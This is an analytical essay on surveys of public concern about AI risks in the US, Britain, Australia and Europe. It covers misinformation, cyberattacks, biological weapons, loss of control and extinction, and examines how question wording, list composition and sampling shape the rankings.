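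The average doesn't show how divided respondents were about AI. 15% thought its impact would be catastrophic, the same share as for a conflict between major countries, but 22% thought it would be minimal or minor, compared with 6% for such a conflict. Another 15% had no opinion about AI's impact, and 16% had none about synthetic biology, compared with 7% for natural disasters. A low average can therefore reflect division and uncertainty as well as a lack of worry.

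Respondents put the chance of harmful consequences from AI in general at 45%, but the chance of AI-enabled cyberattacks affecting many Americans at 66%, even though a serious AI cyberattack is itself a harmful consequence of AI. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey treated AI in general as a global risk, which had to threaten a tenth of humanity, and cyberattacks as a governance challenge, which had to affect only "large numbers" of Americans. Still, people often judge a concrete event to be more likely than the vague category it belongs to, and that may have happened here. A survey that lists "harm from AI" as one item can find much less worry than one that lists specific harms.

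### Giving each person only some of the items

Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent about five global risks and five AI challenges, with two ratings for each risk and three for each challenge. Each person therefore gave 25 ratings, instead of the 69 needed to cover every item. Respondents who are less tired are less likely to give the same answer to every item.

The results still represent the whole sample, because the people who rated AI are a random selection of the 2,000. Random assignment also varies which items appear together. If everyone rated AI straight after weapons of mass destruction, AI might look harmless by comparison, but varying the items partly cancels out such effects.

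Only 573 of the 2,000 respondents rated AI as a global risk, so the margin of error is about 1.9 times as wide as it would have been if all of them had. The draw was also uneven for some reason, with 1,073 people rating food crises. This does not bias the averages if the draw was random, but it left fewer ratings for the other risks.

Comparing one person's ratings of different risks is even harder. Each respondent had just under a 10% chance (5/15 × 4/14) of seeing both of two particular global risks, so only about 190 people would have rated both AI and cyberattacks. That is too few to say much about whether the same people feared both. The ranking is based on averages from different groups, and no respondent ranked all 15 risks.

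### Sixteen concerns in October 2025

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and free tools on reasoning, instead asked every respondent to rate every concern. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). They saw the concerns one at a time in random order and answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

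Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first. Scams and manipulation of individuals ranked second, and authoritarian control, mainly through surveillance, ranked third. Job losses were fourth, the concentration of power fifth, and "slaughterbots", a dramatic name for autonomous weapons, sixth.

Loss of control appeared in two forms. Humans gradually ceding more decisions to AI came seventh. Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th, one place below people passing off AI work as their own. The gradual version came with familiar examples, such as software choosing which videos people watch, while superintelligence was something nobody had yet seen. Suffering by AI systems came last, and Travis M. suggests this may be because it seemed speculative. The same explanation could apply to superintelligence.

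The list had no item for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The closest item to a cyberattack was the one on scams, which mentioned phishing messages and cloned voices. It ranked second, which suggests that people were very concerned about criminals using AI against individuals, but the ranking doesn't show how they would have rated an attack on a power grid.

Clearer Thinking recruited its participants through an online platform, and Travis M. mentions no quotas or weighting. Of the participants, 74% said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. The ranking is suggestive but doesn't reliably measure American public opinion.

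Rating every item does help with comparisons. If the same n people rate two items, the margin of error for the gap between the averages is:

margin = 1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r)/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how far they spread around their average, and r is the correlation between the two items. If different people rate the two items, r is 0. In the Clearer Thinking study, the average correlation was 0.48, which makes the margin 28% narrower than it would be if r were 0. The margin shrinks because a generally anxious person rates both items high, so the effect of the anxiety cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. If the correlation had been the same in 2018, and all 2,000 respondents had rated every global risk without tiring, the margins for gaps between risks would have been less than half as wide.

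Travis M. warns against reading much into the order of items whose confidence intervals overlap. This is sensible but slightly too cautious here, because comparing separate intervals ignores the correlation between ratings. Even by this stricter test, the intervals for the top three concerns did not overlap with those for the bottom 12, and only the interval for job losses overlapped with any of the top three.

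In a factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for common causes behind many answers, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. Each item therefore measured, in large part, how worried a person was about AI in general. People differed mostly in this overall concern, and much less in which concerns they put first. Three quarters of participants had an average score above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and every item except AI suffering also averaged above 2.

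Before seeing the list, 55% of respondents expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Just 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. Survey questions about "AI" that don't specify who would be harmed probably produce results close to the higher figure.

### Whether longer descriptions raise concern

Clearer Thinking also tested whether longer descriptions changed the ratings. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half read the definition followed by a longer description with examples. The average rating was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail is unlikely to skew a survey much.

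That goes a little further than the evidence. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85, a comparison of 200 people with 203 would have a margin of error of about 0.17. The true effect could then be anything from zero to about 0.3 points, and 0.3 points is larger than many of the gaps that decide a ranking. The published result is also an average over all 16 items. The long description of superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth, while the one for low-quality AI content mentioned poor search results. Extra detail might raise concern about superintelligence but not about low-quality content. The experiment does make it unlikely that extra detail turns a mildly concerned public into an alarmed one.

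### Australians put unsafe AI first

The risks ranked quite differently in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) than in the American surveys. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research surveyed 1,141 Australian adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024, using an opt-in panel with quotas for gender, age and state. They asked how concerned people were about 14 possible bad outcomes.

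To weight the results, they first modelled how answers varied with sex, age, state and education. They then predicted an answer for every combination of these traits and weighted each prediction by the number of people with that combination in the 2021 census. This gives steadier estimates for small groups than the usual, simpler weighting does.

In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) report that Australians were most concerned about AI that is unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. The next group of worries included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment and AI failures that damage critical infrastructure. Biological weapons were another misuse risk that caused high concern. People were least concerned about AI-assisted surveillance and about bias in automated decisions.

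So misuse ranked about level with job losses, and both ranked above surveillance, the problem that Americans had thought most likely in 2018. It is less clear whether loss of control came first, because the top item combined safety, trustworthiness and values. Someone could have rated it highly because they feared a takeover by machines, because a chatbot had given them a wrong answer, or for many other reasons. In the 2018 American survey, the closest item, value alignment, was in the middle of the list on both measures.

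The sponsor may have influenced the list of risks. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the project, and many people in the effective altruism movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Noetel and colleagues also argued that the results called for stronger regulation. This does not mean that they distorted the answers, but researchers who think catastrophic risk is important tend to include more items about it, and Australians could express concern only about the risks they were shown.

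Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), another survey by campaigners for regulation, reports that the top three concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, as they had been six months earlier. This differs from the other survey's top three, but jobs and criminal misuse are near the top of both.

In the 2025 wave of SARA, which had 933 respondents, the researchers asked about trade-offs. According to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Stating the probability removes one ambiguity of worry questions, because everyone is judging the same chance. However, the 80% measures what people would want if the risk were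 5%, so it could include people who would oppose a real delay because they think the actual risk is close to zero.

### What makes a threat "serious"

A much larger Australian survey allows a direct comparison of three measures. In July 2025, the Australian National University's National Security College asked 6,049 adults about 15 threats to the country, including the use of AI to attack Australian people or businesses. It used Life in Australia, a panel run by the Social Research Centre, according to ANU Reporter's *Australians rate AI, economic crisis and disinformation as leading security threats*.

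In *No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026), every respondent rated how serious each threat would be over the next ten years. Each respondent then rated five randomly chosen threats for likelihood and consequences over the next five years. The sample was large enough that each threat still received about 2,000 of these ratings, which is about the number of respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

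| Threat | Moderate or major threat | At least "likely" | Major or catastrophic consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks | 77% (1st) | 89% (joint 1st) | 62% (joint 8th) |
| Severe economic crisis | 75% (2nd) | 85% (6th) | 76% (2nd) |
| Disinformation | 73% (4th) | 89% (joint 1st) | 51% (13th) |
| Attack on critical infrastructure | 56% (13th) | 67% (joint 12th) | 66% (4th) |
| Foreign military attack | 42% (15th) | 45% (15th) | 80% (1st) |

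One passage of the report gives the likelihood of AI-enabled attacks as 82%, but the separate answers add up to 89%, the figure in the table.

Across all 15 threats, seriousness has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with likelihood and close to zero with consequences. Without foreign military attack, which is an extreme case, the correlations are about 0.75 and 0.3. When Australians called a threat serious, they seem to have meant mainly that they expected it to happen.

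This comparison calls for caution because the time frames differed and respondents skipped the later questions for any threat they had called "no threat at all". Skipping those questions raises the likelihood figures most for threats that many people dismiss. About 9% dismissed a foreign military attack, and if all of them would have called it unlikely, the 45% would fall to about 41%. Such corrections are too small to change the overall pattern.

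If worry works the same way, cyberattacks will rate higher on any question where familiarity affects the answers, because people already encounter cybercrime. A biological weapon or a loss of control would be far more destructive than most cyberattacks but seems remote, and answers about seriousness or worry may reflect that remoteness more than the damage.

The Australian focus groups support this reading. When discussing AI and cyber threats, participants talked mostly about scams, stolen data and cloned voices. One woman's husband had lost about $60,000 to a fake investment promoted by AI-generated celebrities. In the next survey, in February 2026, the college replaced the AI item with "a major cyberattack", and 78% called it a moderate or major threat, almost exactly the earlier figure for AI. Many respondents may have had the same threat in mind both times.

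Medcalf and colleagues also compared the July 2025 results with those from November 2024, when 74% had given AI-enabled attacks one of the two highest ratings. The three-point rise is hard to interpret because the earlier survey labelled only the ends of its scale, and the top label, "very real threat", sounds more like likelihood than severity.

### How the list shapes the ranking

The same risk took very different places in the three AI batteries.

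| Risk | US 2018, likelihood (13 items) | US 2025, concern (16 items) | Australia 2024, concern (14 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 1st | 3rd, as authoritarian control | Near the bottom |
| Job losses | 5th | 4th | Near the top |
| Cyberattacks | 4th | Not listed; scams were 2nd | Near the top |
| Autonomous weapons | 13th | 6th | Near the top |
| AI out of human control | Not listed as such; AI failures were 12th | 7th (gradual) and 13th (superintelligence) | 1st, if "unsafe" AI counts |

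The surveys differed in country, year and questions, so the table can't isolate any one cause of the differences in results. The way each risk was described must explain part of them. "Surveillance" may suggest a camera in a shopping centre, while "authoritarian control" suggests a police state. Results for job losses differed the least, perhaps because everyone understands the term in the same way.

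A risk's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Loss of control came last of three in Deltapoll's British and American results, although more than 60% of people were worried about it. The Clearer Thinking list contained several milder concerns, such as romantic relationships with chatbots. Adding concerns like these to Deltapoll's list could move loss of control from last place to the middle, even if nobody's opinion of it changed.

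Asking people to rate every risk on a long list has an advantage over letting them pick only a few. If a pollster splits loss of control into two items and allows three choices, the two items divide the votes that one would have received, and each seems to worry fewer people. On a rating scale, people can give both a high score. They may still rate each item relative to the ones they have just seen, so the order should be random.

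The low profile of biological weapons in these rankings reflects the researchers' lists more than the public's fears. In 2018 biological weapons shared an item with nuclear, chemical and radiological ones, and in 2025 Clearer Thinking didn't ask about them, so neither survey could rank them separately.

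## Questions about AI and biological danger: the Seismic and CLTR surveys

Almost no one has experienced a biological attack, whereas many people have received a scam message or had a password stolen. Survey respondents asked about AI and biological danger therefore have to rely on films, news reports and memories of Covid-19. Their answers seem contradictory. In 2023, about two thirds of Britons and Americans told Deltapoll that they were worried about AI-enabled biological weapons. Less than two years later, people in five countries, including Britain and the United States, expected AI to do more good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention than in any other area on a long list.

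### Biosecurity as the most hopeful area

Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). It questioned about 2,000 people in each country in June 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Respondents judged how AI would change various social problems over the next five years. They were most hopeful about biosecurity and pandemic prevention, and people with high incomes were especially hopeful. But respondents ranked this issue near the bottom when they rated how serious the same problems were today.

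The foundation that sponsored the survey probably did not encourage this result. It wants the public to press for action on AI, and its main message was that people expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about. Hope about biosecurity was an awkward exception.

### The Swedish version of the question

A Swedish survey shows how the question worked. The think tank Futurion surveyed 2,013 people online between 12 and 20 March 2026 to see how Swedes compared with Seismic's five countries. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse") lists 19 issues, and respondents rated each as a very big problem, a fairly big one, a small one or none at all, or answered "don't know". They then answered a second question about every issue except AI itself: "How do you expect AI to change this in five years?" Futurion reports the answers as a net score:

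net score = % who expect AI to make it better − % who expect AI to make it worse

The biological item read "protection against biological threats and pandemics". Swedes ranked it last of the 19 issues as a current problem and ranked the use of AI 15th. Trippenbach and colleagues describe AI's low ranking in the five countries as the view of "unprompted" members of the public. But if Seismic's question had the same form as the Swedish one, it listed every issue, so the answers were prompted.

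The Swedish respondents were less hopeful than those in Seismic's survey. Futurion's summary describes health care as the only area where they saw more opportunities than risks, though another passage describes it as one of a few. The net score for biological protection was therefore probably near or below zero. With 2,013 respondents, a score near zero has a margin of error of about 3.4 points if 60% of them take a side, and 4.4 points if everyone does.

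The difference from the 2025 result could be due to the country, the date or both. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that Americans became more pessimistic about AI over roughly the same period. In April 2025, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 38% expected the reverse. By March 2026 the figures were 55% and 34%, so the gap had widened from 6 to 21 points. A new survey in Seismic's five countries might therefore find less hope about biosecurity.

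High earners in Sweden (people with a household income above 700,000 kronor a year) did expect AI to help. These are their net scores.

| Area | Net score among high earners |
|---|---|
| Health care | +22 |
| Protection against biological threats and pandemics | +19 |
| The world as a whole | +9 |
| Climate change | +8 |
| The economy | +2 |
| Privacy and surveillance | −3 |
| Unemployment | About −30 |

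High earners were more optimistic about AI in general. Their score for the world as a whole was +9, compared with −17 among people with household incomes of 200,000 kronor or less. But general optimism doesn't fully explain their score for biological protection, which was ten points higher than their score for the world and only three points lower than their score for health care.

The same 2,013 people also said how worried they were about 18 uses and risks of AI. Two of these were biological: "AI creates new chemical or biological weapons" and "AI that creates new viruses and pandemics". Most respondents were "extremely" or "moderately" worried about 16 of the 18, but Futurion does not name the other two in its commentary. Neither biological item was among the five biggest worries, which ranged from 68% to 72% and included scam bots, sexualised deepfakes of children and automated decisions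 in war.

### How people can be hopeful and worried

A net-impact question, such as Seismic's, asks people to weigh the good that AI may do against the harm, while a worry question mentions only the harm. Someone who thinks AI will speed up vaccine development but fears that a terrorist could use AI can consistently answer "better" to the first and "very worried" to the second. The British results fit this pattern. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, reported in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) that 39% of British adults expected AI to make society better and 31% expected it to make society worse. Nine months earlier, a large majority of Britons had been worried about each of the three dangers in Deltapoll's survey.

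If the same people answer two questions, the totals show the smallest possible number who hold both views:

share holding both views ≥ A + B − 100%

Here A and B are the percentages who hold each view. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of American adults expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. These figures add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% must have expected both. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 36% would have. Many people therefore hold both beliefs about AI in general, and it would be surprising if none of them held both about biology.

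Researchers cannot calculate that minimum for biology from net scores. A score of +19 could mean that 19% expected AI to make things better and nobody expected it to make things worse, or that 59.5% expected better and 40.5% expected worse. If 60% of the same people were worried about biological weapons, the smallest possible overlap between them and those who expected AI to make things better would be zero in the first case and 19.5% of all respondents in the second. To find the real overlap, researchers would have to compare each person's two answers.

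Specialists and the public may also understand the word "biosecurity" differently. To specialists, it includes preventing deliberate attacks with engineered organisms. Many other people probably think of vaccines, tests and the next Covid-19, especially when the item mentions pandemics. The high earners gave biological protection almost the same score as health care, which supports this reading. They did not misunderstand the question, which asked about protection, and it is reasonable to think that AI will help doctors detect and treat diseases. But their answers are weak evidence of whether they expect AI to make a biological attack more likely.

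The item is also unusual because "protection against biological threats" is a remedy, whereas items such as "war and terrorism" and "unemployment" are problems. This wording may encourage people to think about how AI could improve protection. That can't be the whole explanation, because Futurion's list also includes "cybersecurity", another form of protection, and according to its summary Swedes did not expect AI to improve that. The word "cybersecurity" probably brings the threat to mind more easily, since people often hear about hackers but rarely about biological attackers.

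The existing surveys can't fully separate these explanations, because they change two things at once. The hopeful results come from net-impact questions about protection, and the worried ones from one-sided questions about weapons. A pollster could fix this by randomly giving each respondent one of four questions:

| | Pandemics | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Net impact | Will AI make pandemics more or less likely? | Will AI make attacks with biological weapons more or less likely? |
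| Worry | How worried are you that AI will help cause a pandemic? | How worried are you that AI will help someone make a biological weapon? |

If the kind of question matters most, the answers will differ mainly between the rows. If people are hopeful because they are thinking of medicine, their answers to the two net-impact questions will be very different. On present evidence, thinking of medicine seems the best explanation for why biosecurity did better than other areas in 2025. The kind of question would explain why net scores generally look more hopeful than worry percentages, but not why biosecurity ranked first when the same question was asked about every issue.

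### Surveys that name biological weapons

Few recent surveys ask about AI and biological weapons alone. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked about them together with other dangers. The Bullfinch Group, a polling company, questioned 2,000 American adults for Demand Progress, a campaign group, between 6 and 11 September 2025. It asked whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous" and gave two examples: developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, and blackmailing users. Of the respondents, 63% answered yes, 17% answered no and 20% were unsure.

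That 63% does not measure worry about biological weapons, because people would also answer yes if they had only blackmail in mind or thought a dangerous use was possible but very unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people know what nuclear weapons do from pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Biological weapons have no equally famous pictures, so the item may alarm people partly because it also mentions nuclear weapons.

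Demand Progress used biological weapons as an argument in another question. Respondents chose between letting people hold AI companies liable for harm and having Congress protect the companies. Only the option to protect companies included the example of AI "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". That option got 20%, while 59% preferred liability. Many people would probably have preferred liability anyway, but the example made protecting the companies hard to choose.

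The AI Policy Institute (2026) also named the danger before asking for an opinion. In June 2026 it told Americans that government experts would test whether new AI models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks, and then asked about a policy of testing before release. Support for the policy does not show whether people were worried about bioweapons before they read the question.

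Seismic wanted to know which messages about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025, it asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling message in each of 15 sets of four. The messages were drawn at random from a list of 18, with three on each of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues report that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, ahead of inequality, mental health and existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe). The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

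This method measures only relative appeal, so the modest result for weapons does not contradict the high worry found in other polls. The result suggests that people who say they are worried about AI-made weapons may be more willing to act on concerns about jobs or children, which affect them more directly.

### The survey for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Public First asked 2,011 UK adults about extreme risks, AI and biotechnology in a single anonymous online survey for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, between 28 October and 5 November 2024. *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)* (Murphy, 2025) announces the survey and describes its method, but the results are in separate tables.

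Public First weighted the answers by raking. In this method, the pollster adjusts the weights so that one trait, such as region, matches the population, then does the same for the next, such as social grade. Each adjustment usually upsets the earlier matches slightly, so the pollster repeats the cycle until all the traits fit. Public First also matched combinations of age and gender, so that young women, for example, had the right weight as a group. With 2,011 people, the margin of error for a result near 50% is 2.2 points, before any increase from weighting.

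The same people answered questions about AI and about biotechnology, so their individual answers could show whether those who fear one also fear the other. A strong link would suggest that many people are uneasy about new technology in general, while a weak one would suggest that they judge the two separately. Either way, finding out what people think about AI being used to design a pathogen would require asking them about that directly.

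### Opinions formed on the spot

When people are asked about something they have never considered, such as AI and biological weapons, they are likely to rely on their general feeling about AI, what the words "biological weapon" suggest, and whatever the pollster has just said. These influences are similar for many people, so a second poll with the same wording could get nearly the same percentage, even if few people held the opinion before they were asked.

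In October 2023, Public First asked the British public about several AI risks (Dupont, 2023, *AI Safety Paper*). Respondents first said whether they were familiar with concerns about each risk, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to happen in the next 30 years and how dangerous it would be if it did. Fake photos and videos were the only risk that a majority were familiar with, and they also scored highest for likelihood. New bioweapons made with AI scored highest for danger, even though few people were familiar with the concern.

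People could rate the danger without knowing anything about AI, because the question told them to assume that it had come true, and they only had to know that a biological weapon can kill a great many people. Their rating is therefore probably sound as a judgment of how bad such a weapon would be. The likelihood rating is less reliable because it depends on what AI can add to a criminal's or a terrorist's abilities, which few respondents could judge.

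When a subject is unfamiliar, people's answers also depend more on the form of the question. Dupont gives the example of an AI as intelligent as a human. When people were given a list of technologies and asked to tick every one they thought likely to be invented within 30 years, 43% ticked this one. In a separate poll that asked about it directly, 72% called it likely. The samples differed, but a gap of 29 points is far too large to be chance. People can easily pass over an item on a list, whereas a direct question makes them consider it.

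New information in a question can change the result too. Gallup, an American polling organisation, asked about the development of AI-enabled weapons and found 39% of Americans in favour and 48% opposed. When it asked people to consider that other countries might develop such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. That possibility is a reasonable ground for changing an answer, but the size of the shift suggests that many people had not yet thought about it.

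In Clearer Thinking's 2025 experiment, longer descriptions of AI risks did not significantly raise concern. This offers limited reassurance here, because even the group with the short version read a definition of each risk, so the experiment could not show how much concern the short definition itself creates. In the 2018 American survey, *Appendix B* defined harmful consequences of synthetic biology as ones causing "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". Respondents who knew nothing about the subject learned from the definition that the harm would be large.

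When Gallup asked whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of five areas of military operations, between 20% and 32% of respondents said they did not know, depending on the area. In the Demand Progress survey, 20% were unsure. That is at the lower end of Gallup's range, perhaps because it is easier to say that AI could be dangerous than to judge its effect on a particular military task. Some people without a settled view will still pick an answer, so the share who say they don't know understates how many people have no settled view.

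Answers formed on the spot may also change quickly once people hear more about a subject. Public discussion has changed since Seismic and Public First did their interviews. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented an AI-assisted biological attack to a general readership as a plausible danger. As such reports become more common, more respondents will have a specific danger in mind when they read "biosecurity", and fewer may think only of medicine.

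## Worried about AI, but seldom naming it as a cause of extinction: YouGov and Rethink Priorities

Answers about human extinction depend heavily on how pollsters ask, because extinction is even further from everyday experience than a biological attack. In December 2025, three quarters of UK adults told YouGov that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity. Four months earlier, YouGov had asked people in Britain and eight other Western countries to pick the likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, and on average only 13% picked AI. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does polling and policy research, has also asked people to name causes without a list and to estimate the probability of extinction.

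### Choosing from a list

YouGov ran the list survey in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in August 2025. It asked people which of the causes, "if any", they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and let them select up to three. English, Posthofen and colleagues at YouGov give the nine-country average for five of the causes. YouGov (2025) published the full American results, from 1,128 adult citizens interviewed between 14 and 16 August.

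| Cause | Nine-country average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61% | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 40% | 34% |
| A pandemic | 30% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | – | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 13% | 16% |
| A volcano, tsunami or similar event | – | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | – | 12% |
| The loss of the bees | 14% | 11% |
| Solar flares | – | 7% |
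| Zombies | – | 3% |
| Aliens | – | 2% |
| Something else | – | 5% |
| Don't know | – | 10% |

The limit of three choices kept some people from picking AI, but it can't be the whole explanation. Excluding "don't know", the American percentages add up to 208%. If the 90% who gave an answer had all used three choices, the total would have been 270%. Nobody who gave an answer could leave more than two choices unused, so the missing 62 points mean that at least 31% of adults left one or two unused. Only 16% of adults chose AI, so at least 15% had an unused choice and didn't pick AI.

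The phrase "most likely" probably kept some respondents from naming AI, because a person can believe that AI might end humanity without counting it among the most likely causes. The other items may have mattered too, since "robots" can easily look like science fiction when listed with zombies and aliens.

### Rating one danger at a time

In December 2025, YouGov asked UK adults how concerned they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to humanity". It found that 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (75% combined, before rounding), while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. YouGov interviewed 1,287 adults online on 4 December for its general questions about AI, and 1,187 on 8 December for questions about AI taking actions. Both dates were well before the September 2026 warnings about AI. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after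 those warnings.

As in Deltapoll's survey, respondents could express concern without having to choose between dangers. They were also agreeing to a weaker claim than extinction. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment or a terrible war could reasonably call AI a threat to humanity without expecting humans to go extinct.

American surveys allow a closer comparison because YouGov's regular question there does mention extinction, asking how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In late June 2025, 43% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned. Less than two months later, 16% chose AI from the list. Both questions were about extinction, and the country, company and type of panel were the same, so most of the 27-point gap must come from the form of the question.

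Different questions produced an even wider range of results in April 2023. YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults that month, and Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies.

| What Americans said in April 2023 | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| They were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
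| This was at least somewhat likely, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| It was at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| It was at least moderately likely within ten years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI was the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

Differences in the samples and answer scales can't explain a range from 46% to 4%. A time limit excludes people who think the danger is real but distant. Rethink Priorities asked about both periods in the same survey, and the result was more than twice as high for the longer one.

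AI looks less important compared with nuclear war when survey questions allow fewer choices. In April 2023, YouGov also asked Americans to rate nine possible causes of extinction separately, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 1.4 times as many as were concerned about AI. When people could choose up to three causes in August 2025, they chose nuclear war 3.4 times as often as AI. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, 42% chose nuclear war, more than ten times as many as chose AI.

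### How naming a danger adds to concern

Some of the concern about AI probably arises because the pollster mentions it. In April 2023, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it, and 53% that a pandemic would. Nuclear war is only one way humanity could end, so it makes little sense to be more concerned about extinction from nuclear war than about extinction in general. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, which may also have led Americans in 2018 to rate AI-enabled cyberattacks as more likely than harm from AI in general.

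The same thing may happen with AI, though the evidence is weaker. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned. That is slightly fewer than in most of its polls that named AI, although AI is itself a technology. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

YouGov did rule out earlier questions in the poll as a source of inflated concern. In a poll of 20,810 Americans in early April 2023, it had asked about extinction after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought these questions might have frightened people. In the survey of 1,000, YouGov asked neither question before the one about extinction, and it asked people about their concern only if they had not called extinction by AI impossible. Concern was 46% in both polls.

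### Whether people see AI as an existential threat

English and colleagues concluded from the nine-country results on AI that publics seem "unlikely to consider it an existential threat", and noted that about as many people had chosen AI as had chosen the bees dying out. That conclusion is too strong, because the results show only that few people put AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, not what the rest think of AI. In YouGov's own American survey of April 2023, only 10% called extinction by AI impossible and 44% called it at least somewhat likely.

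The list also treats the causes as separate, although AI could cause several of them. A respondent who fears that AI will help terrorists make a virus may choose "a pandemic", and one who fears that a faulty military AI will launch missiles may choose "nuclear war". Neither counts as worried about AI. Nobody knows how common such answers are, but if they are common, the list understates concern about misuse.

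The British 75% is also not evidence that most people live in fear of AI. Rethink Priorities suspected that respondents might understand "concerned" in several ways, so it asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Rethink Priorities found much less worry than YouGov had found about extinction alone, even though its question covered every harm from AI, including job losses.

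A later poll for The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So only about 2% both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue, and most of the 6% who made it a top issue must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

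Worried people may still put more immediate problems first, and a voter who expects extinction in 200 years has little reason to make it an election issue, so "don't care" is too harsh a description of the quarter. Rethink Priorities found a similar view among Americans who disagreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 36% of whom thought other problems were more important.

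Extinction is also a much more extreme outcome than the dangers that Deltapoll asked about in 2023. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April 2026. It listed 15 possible results of AI and asked each respondent about ten, chosen at random. The table below shows some of the answers, with the separate extinction question in the last row.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
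|---|---|---|
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| The facilitation of criminal activities | 39% | 30% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 27% |

A decline in human oversight is much milder than a complete loss of control, and could mean only that a bank lets software decide on loans, but three times as many people were very concerned about it as about extinction. Polls about extinction therefore can't be used to measure worry about loss of control.

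### Naming causes without a list

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a Rethink Priorities survey of 1,452 British adults, conducted between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Respondents wrote the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

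Elsey and Moss compared the results with a 2023 YouGov survey in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Written down unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nuclear weapons shared a category with other weapons of mass destruction in the unprompted survey, but many people wrote only "war", which the researchers counted separately. The two categories together totalled 75%. That explains why fewer people appear to name nuclear war when they aren't given a list.

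The same explanation doesn't work for AI. People were only about half as likely to name AI without a list as to choose it from one, even though nearly everyone in the unprompted survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of the causes people wrote down, but 8% or 9% of those chosen from YouGov's list.

Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but fear that writing it down would look silly, and seeing it listed reassures them that the answer is respectable. The unprompted question also covered only the next century, which may have contributed.

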